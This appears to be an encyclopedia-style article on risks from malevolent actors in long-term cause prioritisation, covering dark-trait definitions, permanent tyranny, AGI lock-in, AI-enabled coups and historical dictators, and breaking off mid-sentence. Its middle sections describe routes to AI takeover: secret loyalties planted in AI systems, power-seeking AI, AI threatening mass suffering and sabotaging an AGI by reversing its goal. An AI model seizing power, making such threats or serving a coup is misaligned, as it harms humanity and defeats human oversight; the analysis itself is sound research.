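# Risks from malevolent actors in long-term cause prioritisation

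## What malevolence means and how risks are ranked

Risks from malevolent actors are the dangers that arise when people with cruel, callous or vengeful dispositions gain great power. Some writers also apply the phrase to AI systems with comparable tendencies. Researchers in long-term cause prioritisation study these risks as part of working out which of the world's problems most deserve extra money and labour, counting future generations alongside the living. Much of their work is about human extinction, but a smaller literature is about futures in which humanity survives under a ruler who is indifferent to its welfare, or who enjoys its suffering, and whom nobody can remove. This raises the question of how to rank the danger of such permanent rule against extinction.

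Extinction is worse than even a murderous dictatorship if only deaths count, because most people stay alive under such a regime. The comparison is much harder if future lives also count, because it then depends on how bad those lives are and how long the regime lasts.

### Two definitions of malevolence

The narrower of the two main definitions comes from David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They built it on the dark tetrad, a group of four overlapping personality traits that psychologists have studied at length:

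- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with little regard for morality and a fixation on power or wealth.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance, a hunger for admiration and a lack of empathy.
- Psychopathy: boldness and callousness without guilt, along with impulsive and antisocial conduct.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, so some psychologists propose that the traits share a common core, called the Dark Factor.

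Psychologists did not design their measures to assess world rulers, and some parts suit that purpose imperfectly. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, one of the most common scales, groups its twenty items into two factors. The first covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and the absence of guilt, and the second covers impulsivity, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann suspect that a person high on the first factor and low on the second is more dangerous than a person high on both, because someone who is cruel but self-controlled can plan, hide their character and stay out of prison. A high total score may therefore fail to identify the most dangerous people.

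Under a broader definition proposed in 2024, malevolence is a tendency to disvalue, or to fail to value, the well-being of others. This covers the dark tetrad as well as dispositions outside it, such as vengefulness and spite. A spiteful person is willing to become worse off in order to harm someone, whether or not he enjoys the result, whereas a sadist enjoys the suffering and may lose nothing by causing it. Retributivism, the view that making wrongdoers suffer is good in itself, is closely related, but it is a moral position rather than a trait, and a mild-tempered person could hold it on purely intellectual grounds. On this approach, a malevolent actor is an agent markedly more likely than others to harm people because of malevolent tendencies.

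The broader wording covers both rulers who place no value on their subjects' welfare and rulers who place negative value on it. Rulers of the first kind will sacrifice people who are in their way but have no reason to hurt those who neither help nor threaten them, while rulers of the second kind will spend resources to make people suffer. The broader wording also applies to almost everyone unless it specifies a degree, because almost everyone cares less about strangers than about themselves and so fails to value others' well-being to some extent.

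Both definitions treat malevolence as a continuum, which Althaus and Baumann compare to extraversion or intelligence. Many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's minor embarrassment, but very few would enjoy watching torture or would kill old friends to secure their own position. Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for people at this far end, who show clear signs of at least some highly elevated tetrad traits. The broader definition sets no such threshold. Clinical labels like "psychopath" rest on cut-off points that are partly arbitrary and sometimes differ between countries. Treating malevolence as a yes-or-no trait can also lead people to assume, wrongly, that someone who sincerely does good works cannot have high levels of these traits. Atrocities can have sources other than malevolence, such as ideological fanaticism.

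### Extinction, permanent tyranny and extreme suffering

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), where "terminal" covers irreversible crippling as well as annihilation. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Its outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition allows tyranny to count. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. On his account, even a cruel regime is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent.

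Extinction risk is one part of existential risk. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would cause extinction. A world government that no rebellion could overthrow, and that kept humanity from achieving all but a small part of what it might have, would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died early. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far. The standard example in this literature is a sadistic ruler with advanced technology and no remaining opponents. Althaus and Baumann class permanent rule by a malevolent global dictator as an existential risk, since it would close off any better future, and as a significant s-risk, since nobody would be left to restrain the dictator's sadism.

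A made-up scale, with extinction at 0 and a flourishing future at 100, shows why the difference matters for ranking. An indifferent dictator, under whom people still led tolerable lives, might leave the world at 10, which is nearly as great a loss as extinction but still preferable to it. A sadist with lasting control might leave it at −50. Anyone who accepts that a future can fall below zero has to accept that some tyrannies would be worse than extinction, but can still dispute how likely those tyrannies are and how far below zero they lie. The objection that human survival always leaves room for hope applies only to tyrannies that might end, and the tyranny in dispute is permanent.

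Such a ruler would need both decisive influence, which is enough power to settle how civilisation develops against everyone else's wishes, and lock-in, a state in which values or rulers become so entrenched that later change is very unlikely. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, separates the same two steps. A regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Either condition can hold without the other. Someone might conquer the whole world, then die and leave heirs who relax his rule, or a set of values might become permanent without any single ruler imposing them.

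People disagree about whether any political system could last that long. In *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, an online discussion, a sceptic doubts that any oppressive system could survive more than a hundred generations, because bad mate choices, regression to the mean and genetic drift upset rulers' plans within a few. Another participant replies that technology changes much faster than biology evolves, so a world government might use genetic engineering to make its subjects docile. The sceptic's argument is good against hereditary dynasties but much weaker against a regime whose ruler does not age or whose enforcers are machines. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Althaus and Baumann quote, adds that an ideology only has to last until some event locks it in.

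### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Comparing a tyranny with a pandemic requires a common measure. The usual one in cause prioritisation has three factors: scale (how much good would come of solving the problem), tractability or solvability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort it receives already). According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a formal version in late 2014. In that version each factor is a ratio:

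good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Multiplying the ratios in the order scale, tractability, neglectedness cancels the middle terms and leaves what a donor wants to know, the value of a little more work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a problem receives $10 million a year and that doubling this would solve 1 per cent of it. An extra $100,000 raises the budget by 1 per cent and, if each added dollar achieves the same amount, solves about 0.01 per cent of the problem. If the problem already received $1 billion a year, with the same tractability, the same gift would solve 0.0001 per cent, a hundredfold difference due to neglectedness alone. The reason to expect this pattern is that returns diminish as people take the best opportunities first.

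Longtermists, who hold that helping future generations is a key moral priority, apply the formula to the far future because doing so greatly increases the scale of some problems. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd calculates, in a deliberately oversimplified way, that 100 million years would hold a million generations at one per century. He also compares a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1 per cent worse if only present people count, but vastly worse if future generations count too, because it prevents all of them from existing. The same reasoning applies to tyranny, and Todd's definition of an existential risk includes the lock-in of a worse future. Future people also cannot vote or buy anything, so he expects markets and governments to neglect them.

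80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* includes a table for scoring scale, in which a given cut in the risk of extinction earns the same score as an equal proportional rise in the expected value of the future (the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability). This equivalence allows a permanent dictatorship to be ranked alongside an asteroid impact. It also requires a good deal of judgement, and 80,000 Hours describes the trade-offs between its different measures of scale as extremely uncertain.

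*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, by MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, offers a companion formula that deals with duration more directly. It expresses the value of changing some feature of the world as the product of three terms. Significance is how much better or worse the feature makes the world while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is the proportion by which an action changes that duration. If one of two equally cruel regimes were expected to last ten years and the other ten thousand, shortening the second by 1 per cent would be worth a thousand times as much as shortening the first by 1 per cent. Arguments about permanent tyranny depend mostly on persistence, which is why the doubts about permanence matter so much.

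The result of the three-factor formula depends on how a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* treats malevolence as a risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance or severity of several catastrophes, including great-power conflict and totalitarian rule. Its scale is then the sum of what it adds to each, and a careless analyst will count the same benefit twice, once under malevolence and again under war. Jim Buhler, quoted with approval in *Choosing a research topic is a whole research project in itself*, suggests that the expected loss from malevolence might be large enough to make it a priority area in its own right.

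Neglectedness raises a similar difficulty. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people who consciously aim at a problem, and accounts for indirect effort by lowering the problem's tractability score. Hardly anyone works explicitly on malevolence, but courts, elections and constitutional limits on office already restrain cruel rulers. An analyst who counted only the direct effort, without lowering the tractability score to reflect these institutions, would overstate what a newcomer could add.

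### How the cause area began

Writing on permanent tyranny is older than writing on malevolence. Bostrom's 2002 paper described several versions. In one, a fundamentalist movement comes to dominate the world and uses surveillance or mind control to make its government immune to revolt. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, so that the future reflects only that group's values. He also imagined an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer, that improved itself too fast for anyone to keep up and then prevented others from uploading. He wrote that the resulting world would reflect the preferences of one egoist and in the worst case would be "worse than worthless".

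In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan observed that the main totalitarian states had been short-lived. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin's death. Caplan asked whether this brevity was inherent or accidental. Totalitarianism hardly belonged among global catastrophic risks if it was inherently brief, but was one of the most important if the brevity was luck.

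Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders remains committed to it. A totalitarian state with freer rivals must either expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously far behind. A world government would have no rivals and so would not face this dilemma. Caplan therefore warned against any technology that helps to solve the succession problem and any political movement towards world government. He made the full argument in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter in a volume on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, where he estimated the probability of a lasting world totalitarian government at 5 per cent.

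Bostrom was concerned with what a takeover would do to humanity's potential, and Caplan with the kind of regime and the conditions that sustain it. Neither made the ruler's personality the main subject. In an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 April 2020, Althaus and Baumann focused on character, asking which people reach positions of extreme power and whether anyone could keep the most dangerous of them out. The forum and 80,000 Hours now both have pages titled "Risks from malevolent actors", after the essay. Althaus and Baumann called the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader risk factors, such as international conflict and the erosion of institutions, "fairly weak", and said they were only somewhat confident in those connections.

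## Theory: why harmful intent with lasting control is a separate concern

The evidence that malevolent leaders worsen wars and weaken institutions is thin, as Althaus and Baumann conceded. But the case for worrying about such people also has a more direct form, which needs few of those links. It has four premises:

1. As technology matures, what happens in the world depends less on nature and accident and more on what powerful agents want.
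2. Some agents want others to suffer, and some do not mind if they do.
3. Advanced technology could remove the checks that brought past tyrannies to an end.
4. An AI system that does what its operator wants would serve a cruel operator as readily as a kind one.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect that a cruel agent with lasting control could do more harm than any accident, and that making AI more obedient would not prevent that harm.

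The premise about obedient AI is nearly true by definition. Intent-aligned AI does whatever its operator wants, so it would torture prisoners if its operator wanted that, unless someone had built it to refuse. David Althaus's *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes an interview in which Holden Karnofsky said that a world of very capable AIs doing exactly what humans want would be "very scary", partly because a head of state with bad values would not become nice after gaining power. The other three premises need more argument.

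### Natural, incidental and agential harm

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts the possible sources of vast future suffering into three classes. Natural harm involves no powerful agent, as when wild animals starve or die of disease. Incidental harm is a by-product of an agent's pursuit of something else. Factory farming, for example, causes great misery because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and the people responsible either do not care or will not pay for a gentler method. Agential harm is intentional. Baumann's examples are sadism, hatred of an outgroup, vengeance for real or imagined wrongs, and threats made and carried out in an escalating conflict.

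Better technology makes it easier for people to get what they want, so it tends to reduce harms that nearly everyone wants to prevent but can increase harms that someone intends. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800 because nearly everyone wanted them to fall and people gradually acquired the means. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the dangers of dogmatic and violent belief systems, extends this trend to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has close to the greatest possible control over nature. Natural and accidental harms dominate today, but on this view intentional harm will plausibly become the main kind later, because it is the only kind that someone with power is trying to produce.

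Technical progress can also cause incidental harm, which complicates this argument. Factory farming is one product of such progress, and Baumann described future harms that could be much larger. For example, an advanced AI system might simulate huge numbers of minds to study human psychology, and those minds might be able to suffer. A commenter on Althaus's essay made the same objection and added that the most effective way to align AI systems might involve treating them terribly. Althaus agreed that technology does not reliably improve morals. He still worries more about intended harm, mainly because the more technological power agents have, the more their basic preferences determine what the universe looks like. He added that altruists would find it much harder to trade with agents who value suffering than with merely selfish ones.

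Suppose a company saves 2 units of resources by using a method that causes suffering. People who care about the victims can offer it 3 units to switch, and it will accept, because it never wanted the suffering. A sadist who values the same suffering at 50 units will refuse anything less than 50. He may also threaten to cause more suffering once he notices that others will pay him to stop. This is a good argument that intended harm is harder to buy off, but it does not show whether intended or incidental harm will be more common, and indifferent agents greatly outnumber sadistic ones. Baumann called his scenarios informed guesses and did not rank intended harm against incidental harm. He said only that natural harm seemed less worrying than the other two, since nothing suggests that suffering is common elsewhere in the universe or that a vast new natural source of it will appear.

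Some people enjoy cruelty, which is enough to support the weakest form of the premise about harmful wants. Retributivism may make such wants much more widespread than sadism alone would. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* includes a survey of adults in six countries, with 1,084 respondents left after screening. It counted those who agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, and who also answered elsewhere that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. They made up between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The samples came from online panels, the screening removed almost two-thirds of the original 3,082 participants, and many people answered inconsistently. Agreeing with a survey statement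 about hell is also weak evidence that someone would help create one. Still, the figures count against the assumption that only a handful of disturbed individuals would want such a thing.

### How a small group could seize power

Rulers have always needed many people to obey them. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the point that even dictators need soldiers to apply force and civil servants to run the government. They also need workers, whose taxes pay for both. Any of these people can refuse, stall, leak plans or change sides.

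If an order needs a thousand people to carry it out, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is about 1 in 23,000. Real soldiers do not decide independently, and a ruler can frighten or replace the reluctant ones, so many orders have been obeyed that this calculation would make very unlikely. Copies of a single AI model share the same dispositions, so they will tend to comply or refuse together. If they replaced the thousand people, whoever trains the model would largely decide whether such orders are carried out. Training could also prevent abuse, since a model trained to refuse unlawful orders would refuse them everywhere.

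Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies three dangers from AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The most straightforward is an AI workforce loyal only to the leaders of an institution, so that a president could order a crackdown without asking any human to take part. A developer could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, which an army might then buy without knowing about them. And a few people might gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems, which would give them better plans and weapons than anyone trying to stop them. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the leading AI companies or projects, and coups could happen even in established democracies.

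This argument is about seizing one country. Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, thinks that similar dynamics could let somebody take over the world, and considers this danger comparable to that of AI systems taking over by themselves. The argument is weaker for the world than for one country, because other states would have their own AI systems and nuclear weapons. The mechanism also has little direct evidence. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong forum post, describes it as convincing but newly formulated, with little empirical work so far.

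An ambitious general or a frightened president need not be cruel to use the same tools, and coups that need little bloodshed might attract people who would never have killed to gain office. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* concedes that malevolent people and fanatics may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. The argument for singling them out depends on what they would do after taking power.

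### How a regime could last

Popular protest has a poor record against the worst regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. To be permanent, a tyranny would therefore have to survive its ruler's death, gradual drift in his successors' values, rebellion at home and attack from abroad.

Technology might deal with the ruler's death directly, by greatly extending his life or running a copy of his mind on a computer. Drift is the harder problem, and it is the main subject of *AGI and lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, would make it technologically feasible for a regime to perfectly preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values. The regime could also build institutions out of AGI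 systems that would, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Values normally change as they pass from one generation of rulers to the next. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, had the names of other gods erased and put up monuments meant to last forever. After his death the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments. He could not ensure that his successors wanted what he wanted, because children and officials never learn a ruler's values exactly and have interests of their own.

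Engineers can copy a file exactly, store the copies far apart and use error-correcting codes to detect and repair damage, so each generation does not have to relearn its contents. A regime could store a description of its aims in this way, or even a copy of the founder's mind to consult when the description was unclear. It could test each new AI official against the stored version before giving it any authority, and replace officials that had changed. Such a regime would be much less likely to decay in the way Bryan Caplan hopes totalitarian regimes will, through new leaders losing faith in its ideology.

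The physicist Jess Riedel, one of the three co-authors, defines lock-in in a way that matches this picture. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel considers values locked in when a single AGI authority is at the top of the world order and its values do not change. Such an authority would face no foreign army, and it could use AI surveillance and AI police to deal with rebels.

Neighbours of a regime that ruled only part of the world might leave it in place. They might be unable to remove it, if future weapons favour defence over attack as nuclear deterrence already does, or they might decide that a war was not worth fighting. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives this possibility some weight, since a cruel regime with only 1 per cent of the reachable universe could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale. If so, a malevolent ruler could bring about an s-risk without decisive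 influence over everyone, as long as others left him alone.

Finnveden and his colleagues claimed that lock-in would become technically feasible, not that anyone would attempt it or succeed. The regime would have to be good at alignment, because a ruler who misdescribed his aims to his AI officials would preserve the mistake. He would also have to want his present values to bind his future self. A ruler who expected to live forever might prefer to keep his options open, which would lock in his rule without locking in any particular policy.

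### Buhler on malevolence and recklessness

A careless ruler or laboratory could also cause a catastrophe with AGI, and careless people are more common than cruel ones. Jim Buhler argued in 2023 that malevolence still deserves separate attention, for reasons that depend on the actor's motive.

The simplest reason to treat harmful intent as a separate concern is that reckless people tolerate a risk of disaster, while malevolent people may try to increase it and may aim at outcomes worse than extinction. This affects priorities because most work on preventing extinction is valuable only if the future it saves is good on balance. Preventing a future of deliberate torture is valuable even to someone who doubts that it will be.

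Buhler also expected malevolent values to last longer if they won. Altruistic people would probably keep their AI systems correctable because they know they might be wrong. Careless people would not bother to protect any goal for the long term. He thought malevolent people are dangerously likely to try to make their values permanent.

This contrast is weaker than it looks. A careless person could build an AI system that protects its own goals without being told to, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. And cruel people do not always care what happens after their deaths.

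His other main reason is that the values an AI system's makers tried to give it still matter even if alignment fails and the system escapes human control. A small error in copying humane values might lose most of what makes a future good, whereas a tyrant's cruelty might survive a similar error.

Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, also worked out what would have to happen. Humanity must first develop AGI. After that, at least one of these routes must be open:

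- Somebody who values harm for its own sake runs a laboratory that deploys its own AGI, and no other AGI overpowers it immediately. The laboratory may have been a serious competitor all along, or it may have stolen or bought what it needed from the leader.
- Such a person gains control of the leading laboratory's AGI, whether as a key employee, as an official with coercive power over the laboratory or as an outside attacker.
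- Somebody with milder harmful preferences tries to align an AGI with them, and either a process of idealisation or a technical fault makes the result much worse than he intended.
- Somebody with milder preferences sabotages a benevolent AGI by reversing its goal, so that it minimises what it was built to maximise. This works only if the original goal was about welfare and gave more weight to larger numbers of beings.

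Each route is less likely than it sounds because all of its conditions must hold, but a catastrophe needs only one route. Buhler did not assign probabilities. His list also supports his own objection that ordinary security can block some routes without anyone thinking about malevolence. For example, it would stop an ordinary thief who might otherwise break into a laboratory and sell what he found to a malevolent buyer. Buhler also worried that publicising these scenarios might give somebody ideas, and he was quite uncertain whether the case for a separate focus outweighed the case against.

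### AI systems that harm people

The agent in control might be an AI system rather than a person. Most writing on AI takeover is about systems that are indifferent to people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales explains that such a system might still seek power because money, technology and political control are useful for almost any goal. He distinguishes between domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting AI that powerful is speculative. A human dictator would not disenfranchise humanity in his sense, because a human would still be in charge, though everyone else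 might see little difference.

A little notation helps to separate indifference from malevolence. Suppose that an agent ranks outcomes by

V = G + w × W

where G is how far its own project succeeds, W is the welfare of everyone else, and w is the weight that it gives to that welfare. An indifferent AI system has w = 0. In the standard thought experiment, a system that wants only paperclips kills people because it needs their land and metal, and their deaths do not enter its calculation at all. A system that harms people as a means also has w = 0, but some particular harm raises G. It might torture a prisoner for a password, and would stop once it had the password. A system that values harm has w below zero, so it gains whenever W falls, even if its project gets no further.

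If each system were offered a harmless method that worked slightly better than the harmful one, the paperclip maker and the torturer who wants a password would both switch. The system with a negative w might refuse, because the harm was part of what it wanted. Only this system is malevolent in the strict sense. The broader definition also covers agents that merely fail to value welfare. That is reasonable for people, but applied to AI it would count every paperclip maker as malevolent and lose a distinction that matters for the outcome, since an indifferent system has no reason to keep people alive in order to hurt them. Buhler's list likewise covers agents that intrinsically value things like punishment, destruction or harm, and leaves out those that value paperclips.

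Behaviour that looks like hatred can develop without hatred. Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units, where one proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder that tries only to maximise its own units will accept an offer of 1. A responder known to reject anything below 40 will get 40, because the proposer would otherwise get nothing. Training that rewards units could therefore favour a willingness to reject low offers, even though the responder loses units each time it rejects one. That willingness is spite in the sense of accepting a loss to harm someone, and it might persist where it no longer brings any advantage. Experiments are needed to establish whether training produces such tendencies.

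Threats work similarly. A system may threaten mass suffering only to win a concession, and prefer never to carry the threat out. But the target has to believe the threat, so the system may bind itself to act if the target refuses. If it makes a hundred such threats and ninety-five succeed, it carries out five. The most effective threat is whatever the target most wants to avoid, which for a compassionate target means suffering. Althaus and Baumann add that AI systems might inherit a readiness to threaten from malevolent people involved in building them.

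### Whether malevolence is a distinct risk

The main objection, made on the EA Forum's topic page, is that malevolence is probably a risk factor rather than a separate risk. It contributes to many dangers, from extremism to totalitarian rule, and each also has other causes. Wars would still happen without malevolent people, and people who study war already study its leaders.

For most of the damage malevolent actors could cause, their malevolence matters only because it makes the damage more likely. A nuclear war, for example, kills the same number of people whether a sadist or a frightened moderate started it. But when a malevolent agent holds lasting control, the motive also determines what the outcome is like. Two dictators might use the same AI systems to gain the same permanent power, and one might leave his subjects mostly alone while the other tortured them. Calling both cases "totalitarianism"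 hides this difference. The second case also doesn't belong under AI misalignment, since the AI does what its operator asks, or under extinction, since people survive. It might not even require a state, if one person with a superintelligent AI system could do the harm alone.

Part of the disagreement comes from sorting dangers both by outcome, such as extinction or war, and by motive, such as malevolence. Malevolence therefore appears as a contributor to several outcomes. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a chapter on people who might be willing to destroy the world, treats an agent's aims as largely independent of its motives. It lists four aims: killing much of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. People with quite different motives could share any of them. Lasting control by a sadist is unusual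 because the motive cannot be separated from the outcome.

Whether an analyst classes malevolence as a risk factor or a distinct risk affects their estimate of the total risk it poses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that malevolent leaders raise the chance of a catastrophic war from 3 to 4 per cent, and that there is a further 0.5 per cent chance of permanent rule by somebody who values suffering. An analyst who treats malevolence only as a risk factor for war will miss the 0.5 per cent, which may contain the worse outcome, while one who treats it only as a distinct risk will miss the extra percentage point of war risk. The sensible course is to record both, and to leave that extra point out of any separate total for war so that it isn't counted twice.

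The distinction also affects what people work on. If malevolence matters mainly through war and institutional decay, then diplomacy and constitutional reform may reduce the danger without attention to personality. If permanent control by a malevolent agent is a large part of the problem, it becomes more important to ask who can give orders to the most powerful AI systems and whether those systems will refuse some of them. These measures overlap a good deal. The label matters less than whether existing work on war, coups and AI security covers the worst case, and Buhler thought it would be suspiciously convenient if work chosen for other reasons turned out to be the best response to malevolence too.

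### Whether rulers would improve on reflection

A more hopeful reply is that a cruel person might gain control but would not stay cruel, because he would have all the time he wanted and advisers wiser than any human. Some proposals for AI incorporate this hope. Under preference idealisation, an AI system does what its user would want if he knew more, thought longer and were more like the person he wished to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is the best-known version. Others have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible.

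Althaus replies that some harmful values are hard to correct through reflection. Some people with malevolent traits dislike their own urges and would remove them if they could, and reflection might well work for them. Others endorse those urges and regard empathy as weakness. If asked what sort of person they wanted to be, they might say they wanted to be harder. Althaus did not know how many people fall into each group, which matters a great deal to his argument.

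Fanatics pose a related problem. A believer who thinks that God has already revealed the whole truth sees nothing to gain from inquiry, and may regard doubt as a sin. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical leader of a theocratic state who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040, after a career of torture and executions. To change his mind, the AI would have to persuade him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his wishes might conclude that he would much rather it reshaped the world to match his beliefs.

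The sadist is a stronger case than the fanatic. A fanatic's hatred usually depends on factual claims, such as that a certain group is plotting against his own or that a certain book is infallible. If those claims are false and he learned more, the hatred would lose much of its support. The theocrat resists idealisation mainly by refusing to start it. A sadist's enjoyment of pain doesn't depend on a factual mistake, so he could learn every fact and still enjoy it. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether he would then have a reason to stop. Those who think that moral truths exist, and that understanding them moves people to act, have more grounds for hope that he would stop than those who think that reasoning only serves existing desires.

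No one has observed an idealised dictator, so both sides are guessing. The hope also depends on the ruler choosing to reflect. An AI system that follows his current wishes will help him examine his values only if he asks, and he may stop it as soon as the examination becomes unpleasant. Developers could instead align AI with fixed principles that no user can override, which would protect people from a cruel user if the principles were good, but a ruler who already controlled the developers could choose the principles himself.

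## History: leaders, ideologies and mass killing

The historical evidence comes from rulers whose power was great but limited, because nobody has ever held the kind of lasting control that these theories describe. Most of the debate over this evidence is about how much of the killing the rulers themselves caused.

### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Althaus and Baumann start from Hitler, Stalin and Mao because their regimes carried out several of the greatest atrocities on record, and because each man seems to have taken a personal interest in cruelty. Stalin turned on former comrades and friends, gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao also often gave detailed instructions, and he enjoyed watching torture. After the July 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments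 minister, later said that Hitler loved the film and had it shown again and again.

These details suggest sadism rather than a cold calculation about staying in power, but the sources are uneven. Speer had served Hitler to the end and afterwards had good reason to stress the difference between them. The story of Mao's pleasure comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, and many historians of China have criticised its use of evidence. Unlike the death tolls, the claim that these rulers enjoyed cruelty depends on such testimony.

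Althaus and Baumann also point to rulers who came to power in fairly autocratic systems and governed much better. Their examples include Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos I, who inherited Franco's powers and helped Spain become a democracy. The most useful comparison is within the Soviet Union, where Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and governed through the same party, yet did far less harm. This suggests that ideology and institutions don't fully determine how leaders behave.

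Even this comparison leaves a lot uncontrolled. Stalin had already collectivised the farms and destroyed every rival faction, so Khrushchev had less to gain from terror, and the surviving party leaders wanted it to stop for their own safety. The releases also began before Khrushchev was secure. Few people would call Lavrentiy Beria benevolent, since he had run Stalin's secret police, but he pushed through an amnesty in March 1953 that freed about a million prisoners. Khrushchev had helped to carry out the purges of the 1930s as a regional party chief. His career suggests that the person at the top mattered a great deal, and that the same man will behave very differently depending on who is above him.

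### Judging rulers after the event

Psychologists cannot examine dead leaders, and those who write about them know what they did. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians and journalists may notice more signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm. This could make cruelty seem linked to mass killing even if it were not. Suppose that half of all autocrats were privately cruel and that this made no difference to how they governed. If biographers discovered the cruelty of 90 per cent of the cruel autocrats whose regimes had killed millions, but only 20 per cent of the other cruel autocrats, biographies would describe 45 per cent of the mass killers as cruel and 10 per cent of the rest.

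People who met these rulers often misjudged them. Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Churchill thought Chamberlain a fool for it but believed that he himself could trust Stalin, and Truman also thought Stalin could be trusted. Althaus and Baumann take this as evidence that malevolent people are hard to detect, though they allow that some of these expressions of trust may have been diplomatic. The rulers' malevolent traits may look obvious now mainly because we know about their crimes.

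Another problem is that starting with the worst atrocities and looking back at the leaders leaves out cruel autocrats who did comparatively little damage. A fair test would list all autocrats, have somebody rate their personalities without knowing what happened under them, and then compare the ratings with the death tolls. No one can rate Hitler without that knowledge, and it would be difficult for most others.

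Regimes also affect what kind of person leads them. Where officials survive by betraying each other, people who are reluctant to betray will lose, and those who reach the top may become crueller once nobody can punish them. If power itself makes people cruel, a dictator's personality is partly a result of dictatorship. If the system instead promotes people who were already cruel, personality may still cause much of the harm, but removing one ruler will achieve little because his likely successors were selected in the same way.

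### Ideological fanaticism and the atrocity record

Many of the people who carried out these killings seem to have believed that they were doing right. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats belief as central to explaining them. It defines fanaticism by dogmatic certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and readiness to use any means, all of which it treats as matters of degree. Fanaticism is most dangerous when it combines all three. A Nazi who was open to evidence might change his mind, and somebody who hated an outgroup but rejected violence would do much less harm. Strong conviction alone doesn't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he opposed violence and sought allies across racial lines.

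Fanaticism and malevolence overlap but are not the same. Many fanatics are willing to die for their cause, which is unusual in people with strong dark traits, who tend to be self-centred. A serial killer may be malevolent without having any cause. Fanatical movements also contain careerists, conformists and ordinary people looking for meaning, although the essay says their leaders have almost always had highly elevated dark traits. That judgement about leaders has the same hindsight problem as the biographies.

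The essay's historical evidence is a dataset of 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed about 266 million, of whom 181 million, or 68 per cent, died in the ten worst. The essay judges fanaticism a major driver of eight of those ten. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed, and the First World War, which it attributes mainly to competition between great powers. A further breakdown covers only the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million:

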